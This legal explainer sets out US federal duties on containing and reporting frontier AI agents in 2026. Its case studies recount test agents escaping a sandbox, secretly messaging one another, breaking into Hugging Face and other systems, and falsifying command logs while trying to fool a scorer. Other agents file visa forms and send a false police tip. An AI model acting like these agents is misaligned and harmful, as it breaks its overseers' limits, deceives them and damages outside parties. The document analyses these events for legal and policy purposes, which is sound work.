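# What US federal law requires on the security and containment of frontier AI agents in 2026

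## Binding law, voluntary commitments and the terms needed

Several kinds of US federal law bear on how an AI company must control the systems it tests and what it owes others when that control fails. Most of these laws are older than the technology. They became a practical concern in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. A lawyer for a developer in that position would need to know what the company must do, by when, and who can punish it if it doesn't.

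It is hard to determine what federal law requires partly because several documents look like law but are not. In October 2026, a new White House task force on AI declared that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Such a statement creates no legal duty unless a statute or other enforceable instrument backs it. A lawyer therefore has to work out first what each document's terms cover, and then what kind of document it is.

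### Models, agents and sandboxes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Because the term is relative, any law that uses it needs a threshold. Statutes often base the threshold on the computing power used in training. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) set it using a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. A developer therefore cannot tell from public documents alone whether its model is above the threshold. A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model, and laws usually put heavier duties on developers above a certain revenue.

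An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. The legal proposal *Law-Following AI* describes agents as systems that can do many of the things people do on a computer, such as navigating the internet, dealing with counterparties online and writing software.

In one test, Anthropic gave an agent the ordinary task of filling in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the agent found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. According to Hoefer, the agent filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had stayed secure. The agent didn't need to hack anything, because nobody had blocked its access to the open internet.

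A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a developer tests an agent. Containment is the wider term, for all the technical and organisational measures that keep an agent within the systems it is meant to use. The fullest federal list of such measures is in joint guidance from October 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies advise developers to:

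- give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools that its task requires;
- confine its network traffic to a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and pass that traffic through a monitored gateway;
- run agents on infrastructure that the developer uses once, and limit the channels through which agents can communicate with one another;
- build a way to block or terminate an agent quickly;
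- design every control on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

The last item departs most from ordinary software testing, where the program under test does not look for a way out.

Internal deployment means a developer's own use or testing of a model that is not available to the public. A law that takes effect only when a company releases a product does not cover the months before release, which may be riskier. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that developers will often be the first users of their own models, that the models they use internally will mostly be more capable than the public ones, and that developers may run these models with fewer safeguards. The July breach fits this description. OpenAI's researchers were measuring offensive hacking ability, one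 of the models was unreleased, and for the test they had switched off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in the public product.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An "SI agent" in a federal document is therefore an AI agent, not necessarily a superhuman one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with developers. It evidently appears in the October guidance as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

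### Which federal instruments bind a company

A binding rule is an enforceable duty in a statute, regulation, court order or contract. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to the government or the public that carries no penalty of its own if broken. Apart from court orders, which bind the parties they name, a developer's lawyer will deal with six kinds of federal instrument.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Consequence of a breach |
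|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Everyone within its terms | Fines, lawsuits or prosecution, as the statute provides |
| Regulation | An agency, under power from a statute | Everyone within its terms | Penalties under the parent statute |
| Executive order | The President | Federal agencies and officials; private parties only where the Constitution or a statute gives the President that power | None for a company from the order alone, unless such a power supports it |
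| Contract | An agency and a company | The parties | Damages, termination, loss of future work |
| Agency guidance | An agency | Nobody outside government by its own force | None of its own |
| Voluntary accord | Companies and the government | Nobody in law | None of its own |

Executive orders cause the most confusion because they read like commands but are only sometimes binding. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power delegated by Congress, according to Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021), a Congressional Research Service report. Such an order can severely affect private individuals, and Richards cites the one behind the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. More often, orders are directives to officials and agencies that affect private individuals "only indirectly", according to a House committee quoted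 in an earlier report from the same service, *Executive Orders* (2010).

The June 2026 order is of this usual kind. It instructs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers, and it states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Its indirect effect comes from an instruction to the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. This may make prosecution more likely, but it does not change how Congress defined the crime. A later President can revoke the order without Congress's approval.

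Guidance does not bind developers, and the October document describes its practices as voluntary. Guidance can still acquire legal weight. An agency can copy it into a contract, Congress can copy it into a statute, and a court in a negligence suit may treat it as evidence of what a careful developer does. After October 2026, a company whose agent escapes through an unrestricted network connection will find it harder to argue that restricting such connections was not a known precaution.

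Accords are weaker still. At the end of September 2026, six AI companies signed one with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On 3 December, the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted by Political Wire in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord remains nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law. The words "of its own" in the definition of a voluntary commitment matter here, because general laws against deception may apply if a company falsely tells customers or investors that it has kept a promise.

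### Three duties

"What must we do?" covers three legal duties that news coverage tends to run together.

The duty to secure and contain frontier AI agents covers sandboxes, network limits and monitoring. It applies before anything goes wrong, so a company can violate it without hurting anyone.

A workable reporting rule has to define the event that must be reported, name the recipient and set a deadline, and each of these leaves room for argument. The recipient could be the injured company, the government or the public, and the October guidance treats reporting to each as a separate practice. For the deadline, much depends on when it starts to run. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. A short deadline that ran from the event would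 have expired before the company knew there was anything to report, but one that ran from discovery would not penalize the company for taking two months to notice.

Reporting an incident also differs from responding to it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, defines reporting as a formal one-way notice to an authority after the event, and response as containing the damage in real time together with those affected. The slides warn against assuming that a mandate to report can substitute for the ability to respond.

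The duty to answer for harm falls on people and companies. It means paying compensation or facing a criminal penalty, and it takes effect only when somebody brings a case. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that the law imposes duties on persons, that an AI agent is not a person, and that telling one to obey the law is at present like telling a cow to. So when an agent breaks into a computer, the legal question is what the company and its staff did, and what they knew or intended. Existing law is unsettled on who is responsible when no human directed the break-in. News organisations were asking lawyers about this within weeks of the July breach, as in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

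Meeting one of these duties does not satisfy the others. A company may still owe damages even if it reports an incident within the hour, and one with an excellent sandbox may still have to report an agent's escape. The duties can also conflict. Hoefer observes that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew is useful to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, and possibly just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to advise saying little when reporting is optional.

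### The victim of a breach and its source

In July 2026, OpenAI's software breached Hugging Face's systems. Most cyber reporting law addresses the victim of a breach rather than its source. A typical rule requires an organisation to notify someone when an intruder has entered its systems or taken its data. Such a rule applies to Hugging Face's position but has little bearing on OpenAI's.

NIST, the NSA and CISA made this distinction explicit in October. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was. The visa applications look like only a control incident, and the agencies'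 examples of such cases include unauthorised financial transactions and the manipulation of physical machinery. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company.

The definition excludes cases where an agent misbehaves because an outsider planted hostile instructions in content it encounters (a "prompt injection"), since the agencies count that behavior as instructed. In those cases the developer looks more like a victim. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

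OpenAI was arguably a victim of its own agents as well as the source of Hugging Face's loss. The guidance sets its new term beside the existing statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers threats to the integrity, confidentiality or availability of a system and violations of security policies. Under that definition, an agent that exploits a flaw to leave its sandbox has arguably caused an incident on the developer's own network. The definition does not settle the question for a private developer, because it belongs to a statute on the security of federal agencies' systems. But the lawyer should still read the exact wording of each reporting rule before concluding that it protects only others.

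### What "no binding federal rules" claims

As of 5 December 2026, no federal statute or regulation specifically governs the containment of frontier agents or requires anyone to report their escape. Commentators often go further and say that the United States has no binding federal rules for frontier AI, but that broader claim is false.

General laws apply to AI companies, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, August 2026) called the Take It Down Act the main AI-specific federal law so far. That act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report, but it does not regulate sandboxes. The narrow claim also leaves out state law and contracts. An agency could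 have written containment terms into an agreement with a developer, and outsiders might never see them.

Evidence that no federal law requires developers to secure and contain frontier AI agents is necessarily indirect, but the available evidence supports that conclusion. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. A month later, Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called the joint guidance, which is voluntary, the government's most detailed on securing sandboxes for model tests. In November, NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to be clarified. Arnold and Llerena concluded soon after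 the July breach that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to disclose it. However, their analysis covers state AI laws and does not examine each federal reporting statute, so those statutes need to be checked separately.

### The order of the checks

The lawyer begins with the facts, because the legal tests depend on details such as what instructions the agent had, which safeguards were off and when the company found out. The lawyer then asks whether any federal rule, contract or promise governed how the company contained the agent before the incident. Next, the lawyer reads the federal reporting statutes, keeping in mind the difference between the victim of an incident and its source, and then considers the duties under state law and the European Union's AI Act. The lawyer then tests the break-in itself against the CFAA, where the main difficulty is the company's state of mind. The bills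 before Congress come last because they are not yet binding, and the lawyer asks whether each would have changed what OpenAI had to do in July 2026.

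## Establishing the facts of the 2026 agent incidents

The Hugging Face breach is better documented than the other 2026 incidents because both Hugging Face and OpenAI published technical accounts. Hugging Face used its own server logs and records recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and its own network logs. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. For that investigation, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' transcripts, largely with the help of AI.

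A lawyer should read OpenAI's report as the statement of an interested party, because outside counsel was advising the company on its response while it investigated.

### From the escape to the admission

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. They could install software packages through a shared internal service, and a previously unknown flaw in that service allowed them to escape the sandboxes.

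According to OpenAI's log, agents reached the public internet just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), within about a day of the company restarting its cyber tests. On the night of 9 July, another agent got past network controls that had just refused it a connection. Press accounts tend to date the escape to 9 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, for instance, relayed a Reuters report that put it at about that date. For a deadline that runs from the loss of containment, 8 July is the safer date.

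Once online, agents took over a test sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and worked from there. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Early on 11 July agents extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face production server. That afternoon they ran their own commands on a production server, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters of the company's machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

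The public learned of the intrusion on 16 July from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and determined that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, but did not know whose model the agents ran on.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's August report dates this contact to 17 July, but Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a blog post on OpenAI's earlier account, lists it under 16 July. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network, where agents in a later test run were breaking into the company's research systems. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those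 credentials after its own breach, and this overlap revealed the link between the two breaches.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had driven the attack. It also said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but that is true only of the break-in on OpenAI's own network. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed the intrusion into Hugging Face, which ended six days before the alert.

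### Counting actions, agents and days

Hugging Face's first statement reported more than 17,000 recorded events. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) revised this to about 17,600 actions on 27 July, and the counter in the company's animated replay of the attack runs to 17,613. These are the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). The total leaves out most of what the agents did on OpenAI's side.

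METR counted agents and messages instead. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to use the package service as a message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR attributed roughly 95% of the agents to OpenAI's unreleased research model and 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these figures is a count of unauthorised entries, which a lawyer may need, because an action may be a failed attempt and one agent may have made many entries.

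The accounts of how long the attack lasted are easier to reconcile. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, but includes the time the agents spent on the Modal customer's sandbox. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the company's figure of "roughly two and a half days" for its own infrastructure, which fits OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July.

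### The facts that the legal tests need

For this breach or any other, the lawyer needs to establish:

- who ran the agent, on whose equipment, and whether the model was available to the public, since some duties fall only on developers or begin only at release;
- what people told the agent to do, and which safeguards they had switched off;
- what the company had already seen its agents do, since negligence and recklessness both depend on warnings;
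- whose systems and data the agent reached, and what that cost the owners;
- who learned of the incident, and when.

OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure. The people who maintain ExploitGym had no part in it, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI called the main model a "pre-release model", but a week later it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. A rule that covers models on their way to market would apply under the first description but not the second.

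**Instructions and safeguards.** No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to METR, each agent was told to exploit a particular program through one specified vulnerability and warned that any other route would count as a failure. But OpenAI's staff did set the agents a hacking task, using a model trained to be highly persistent. They switched off the cyber filters and ran the model without the public product's standing instructions to stay within bounds and without the automated reviewer that checks risky actions before they happen.

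They also unintentionally set some tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

After the incident, OpenAI tested the safeguards that had been missing, namely the instructions and software that surround its public product, and found that they could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also estimated that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI offered these results as reassurance about its products, but a plaintiff could cite them as evidence that the company could have taken effective precautions.

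The agents' goal is less clear. OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR found that the agents' written reasoning was mostly about learning how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it, and that they recognised the attack as out of scope. The two August reports also seem to conflict on concealment. METR found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent had falsified the record of a command, all of them small tests. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This conflict matters because reporting under the state laws depends partly on whether a model deceived its developer.

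OpenAI had about two months of warnings before the July intrusion. On 8 May an agent that needed files from the internet for its task tried to break through the package service and failed. By 26 May agents had broken through, and around that time an internal team noticed both the message board and forbidden internet access. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated project used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed to create a repository on the platform and set up a relay there. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

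On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew of and reported the flaw to the vendor, JFrog. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

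OpenAI's best argument is that it repaired the flaws it had found and the agents then used a different, unknown one. It also said that the message board's significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, though it conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. After 5 July, it seems hard to call another escape unforeseeable. An attack on Hugging Face was less predictable, unless someone at OpenAI already knew what agents had done there in May.

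**Harm.** On 16 July Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. By 27 July it had narrowed the affected customer content to five datasets and operational records tied to search queries. The datasets all appeared to be connected with the benchmark or a related one, CyberGym. OpenAI's August report describes a deeper intrusion, in which agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system and databases. They copied some private data to public pages, in at least one case in encrypted form. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached a product.

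The harm could easily have been worse. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services used a setting that only simulates the action. Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's first statement includes an estimate of the breach's cost. But Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and any claim for its losses would start with those costs.

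Other parties suffered smaller intrusions. On 28 July OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI's agents also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in the company's own systems on 19 July. This was more than two and a half hours after the first alert and almost three hours before responders began to stop the test runs.

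Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own system but didn't learn the source until 20 July, nine days after the agents first entered its servers. Most of that time passed before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI then told Hugging Face in less than a day, and the public announcement followed a day later. OpenAI's report gives no date for when it told Hugging Face about the earlier use of Hugging Face users' credentials in May.

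### Other incidents and how long the victims waited

Other organisations waited longer to be told. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI's agents also accessed systems of two US agencies, the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

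OpenAI disclosed further cases as it reviewed its records. In its 28 July update, the company said it had found a few accounts that its models had entered during other evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, before the Hugging Face breach. These earlier cases add to the warnings OpenAI had in July if staff knew of them at the time, but if staff found them only in the later review, they show how little the company's monitoring was catching.

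Anthropic and Meta also admitted in the weeks after the July breach that their models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic later had to account for the visa applications and for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, who did not learn its source for more than two months.

| Who waited | When the agent acted | When the victim learned the source |
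|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July |
| Australian government | June | September |
| Philadelphia police | July | Early October |

These cases are public largely because developers looked for them and chose to publish what they found. A count of 19 therefore does not show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than its competitors' do. A developer that has published nothing may have contained its agents well, or it may not have searched its logs.

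### What voluntary disclosure left out

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know. They asked how hard the sandbox had been to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. They also asked how long detection and containment had taken, how quickly the company had warned those affected, and when and how it planned to restart testing.

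OpenAI answered many of these questions, but it chose when to do so. Its update of 28 July, published a day after Hugging Face's long timeline, consisted of seven bullet points. The warnings from May and June appeared in detail only in the August report, five weeks after the announcement. A legislator or regulator who had to act in early August would have judged OpenAI much more favourably on what it could have foreseen.

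Some questions remained open after August. Arnold and Llerena asked whether OpenAI had adequately secured the test environment, and no independent investigator has published an answer. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the security compromise. OpenAI also chose the dates METR could examine, which ended before the 19 July break-in on OpenAI's own network, and it could redact anything not public. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

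OpenAI said it would restart work with its models case by case, under new restrictions, but gave no dates. Arnold and Llerena also suggested that policymakers may need to ask how quickly a developer alerted law enforcement. Hugging Face had alerted law enforcement by 16 July. In its August report, OpenAI described its contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and outside experts, but did not mention the police or any government agency.

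The largest gap concerns individual decisions. OpenAI disclosed that on-call staff let the test run continue on 27 June and that tests resumed on 7 July. It did not disclose who approved the restart, what those people knew about the earlier escapes, or whether anyone objected. A court would need those facts to decide whether the company was careless or knowingly took a risk, and would probably have to get them from internal messages and sworn testimony.

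## What federal law requires before an incident

When OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July 2026, no federal rule required the company to use a sandbox or specified how to build one. Three bodies of binding law are still relevant: consumer protection law, export controls and the security terms in government contracts. They are meant to protect consumers, national security and the government's own information, so any benefit to an outside company whose computers an escaped agent enters is incidental.

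### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against companies with poor data security for more than 20 years, although the section never mentions computers.

In 1994 Congress limited what the FTC may call unfair. A practice now has to meet all three parts of a test:

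- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice need only be "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC could in principle act against an insecure sandbox before any agent escapes. This makes section 5 the closest thing in federal law to a general duty of containment.

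In a case about the July breach, the FTC would probably have the most trouble proving injury. Hugging Face bore the main costs. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers, but a large technology platform is harder to count as one. Hugging Face's users more clearly qualify, but the known intrusion into their accounts and data was limited, and a court might not find the injury substantial without financial loss or a real risk of it. Users who had left their credentials in a public dataset could also have avoided the harm, unlike those whose data was on Hugging Face's private servers.

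On benefits, OpenAI could reasonably argue that a developer can't learn how dangerous a model is without testing it, and that a test with the cyber filters on would have measured something else. But the FTC could accept the need for the test and still object that OpenAI ran it on a network from which agents had already escaped, with monitoring that missed an intrusion lasting days. Better monitoring would not have spoiled the measurement, and by OpenAI's own estimate it would have raised the alarm in time.

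The leading case on unfair security practices is *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide*, which the federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided in 2015. Hackers had broken into the hotel company's network three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken the data of more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that section 5 did not cover cybersecurity, and that the FTC had never told companies what standard to meet. The court rejected both arguments. It held that a company is entitled to notice that the statute could apply to its conduct, but that the FTC does not have to provide a list of required controls. It also held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when criminals cause it. Wyndham settled a few months later, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

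Two parts of the Wyndham ruling would hurt OpenAI. The company could not defend itself by pointing out that no agency had published rules for sandboxes. The judges also thought that Wyndham should have recognised its legal exposure after the second intrusion at the latest, a possible parallel to the escapes that OpenAI's staff saw in May and early July. The warnings may also have reached more senior people than OpenAI's August report suggests. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

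*LabMD v. FTC*, a 2018 decision of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, helps a developer more. An employee of a medical laboratory had installed a file-sharing program that exposed the records of about 9,300 patients, and the FTC ordered the company to adopt a "reasonably designed" security programme. The court assumed for argument's sake that the company's negligence was unfair, but it threw out the order. It reasoned that a command to be reasonable could not be enforced and that the FTC had to prohibit or require specific acts.

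After *LabMD*, an FTC order telling OpenAI to "contain its agents adequately" would be vulnerable to a challenge for vagueness. The decision is binding precedent only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, and OpenAI does business in all of them. The FTC has written more detailed orders since *LabMD*. In a containment case, it could take the details from the October 2026 guidance by NIST, the NSA and CISA, such as a requirement to block all network traffic except to listed destinations.

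The FTC can also bring a separate claim for deception, which doesn't require proof that the security was poor. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent. In 2020, for instance, it charged the video-call company Zoom with promising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could unlock its customers' meetings, and Zoom settled.

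Deception law offered little in July 2026, because OpenAI had promised little about its test environments. In 2023 OpenAI and six other companies had committed to the White House to test models before release and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Those commitments covered what a model might help users do and who might steal it, but not a model that attacks someone else during testing. An awkward side effect of deception law is that a developer who never describes its sandbox in public runs less risk than one who describes it and falls short.

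Even if the FTC wins a case, it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It instead obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Hugging Face could not bring the case itself, because section 5 gives private parties no right to sue. Section 5 therefore required OpenAI to take reasonable precautions in its test environment against likely harm to consumers, but it didn't require any particular sandbox, and it had consequences only if the FTC chose to enforce it.

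### Export controls

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Its rules also count giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

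Commerce returned to the subject on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department uses such letters to tell a single exporter that it needs a licence for transfers that others may make freely. This one required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees.

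Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. By the company's account, reported in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

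Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the letter when it sent it. Other developers therefore could not read it to learn what Commerce expected of them. A US official confirmed that the letter existed, but its stated grounds are known mainly through Anthropic. Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented because it covered access to a model as well as the model itself, and said it left the AI and cloud industries uncertain.

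If Commerce had sent OpenAI a similar letter about its research model, the company would have had to keep foreign nationals away from the model, which would have meant guarding the weights closely and controlling which staff could use it. The company would still have had no duty concerning what the model did to other people's computers. When an agent sends commands to an outside server, the weights stay on the developer's machines and nothing has obviously left the country. But if an agent copies controlled weights to a server abroad, that could be an unlicensed export, and civil penalties for those do not depend on intent.

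### Security terms in federal contracts

Companies that sell to the federal government accept security terms in their contracts. A standard clause lists 15 basic safeguards for any contractor system that handles non-public information about the contract. One is to monitor and control communications at the system's external and key internal boundaries. Defence contractors that hold more sensitive unclassified information must meet 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, including one to refuse network traffic by default and allow it only by exception. Cloud services for federal agencies go through a separate authorisation programme, FedRAMP, which has its own controls.

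The default-refusal rule is close to what the October guidance recommends for agents, and the Defense Department has been an OpenAI customer since 2025. But these terms apply only to systems that store or process the government's information, and a research cluster running a hacking benchmark would normally hold none. If OpenAI's cluster held none, the company could have complied with every federal contract it had and still run ExploitGym in a sandbox with an open route to the internet.

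The assumption needs checking in each case, because developers share infrastructure between projects. In 2025 the defence company Raytheon and a business that had acquired one of its units paid $8.4 million to settle allegations that an internal development system, which staff had used for unclassified work on defence contracts, lacked the required controls. The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, which makes a contractor liable for three times the government's loss if it knowingly misstates its compliance to get paid. Employees can start such a suit themselves and keep part of the proceeds. The Act is a more immediate threat to a developer than section 5, but only for systems within a contract's scope.

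An agency could also write contract terms specifically about AI agents, such as a duty to isolate tests or let inspectors in, since nothing in general procurement law prevents it. These terms need not appear in any published regulation, so the lawyer has to read each of the company's contracts.

### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The federal government has tried once to impose a general duty on frontier developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make them report on their work. The order could apply to private companies because it relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence and makes wilful refusal to answer a crime.

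The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, until Commerce set a different threshold. Developers had to tell the government about:

- their training activities, and the physical and cyber security that protected them;
- who held the model's weights, and how the company protected those;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do harm.

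Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, the results had to include a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them. ExploitGym measures the same ability.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation requiring companies above the threshold to report current and planned training every quarter and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department expected no more than 15 companies to be covered. It never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, described that order as already light-touch. No court ever decided whether a statute about defence production could support a standing duty on AI companies.

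The proposed rule imposed a duty to inform, so it would not have required OpenAI to contain anything even if it had been in force in 2026. If the research model was above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to describe its cyber security to officials and hand over test results. A quarterly notice would have been due in mid-July, and detailed answers some weeks later. Commerce would therefore probably have learned of the May and June escapes only after the breach, unless it had asked about such events earlier in the year. Its questions might still have changed OpenAI's behaviour, because staff who expect to describe their network controls to the government every three months have a reason to check them more often.

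### The voluntary instruments of 2026

Since the revocation, the federal government has relied on agreements and advice, which differ mainly in who does the checking. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts developers' White House commitments and their partnerships with CAISI among the existing building blocks of a safety framework.

| Instrument | Who promised what | Who checks | What follows a breach |
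|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Developers that take part give the government early access to their most cyber-capable models | The NSA and other agencies | The order sets no penalty |
| CAISI agreements | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate in tests before release | CAISI | No known penalty; either side may stop cooperating |
| NIST's work on agents | Nobody has promised anything | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts the guidance | None |
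| White House Accord | Six companies set up four layers of control | The companies' own staff, the auditors they hire and their boards | None in the accord; possibly an FTC case |

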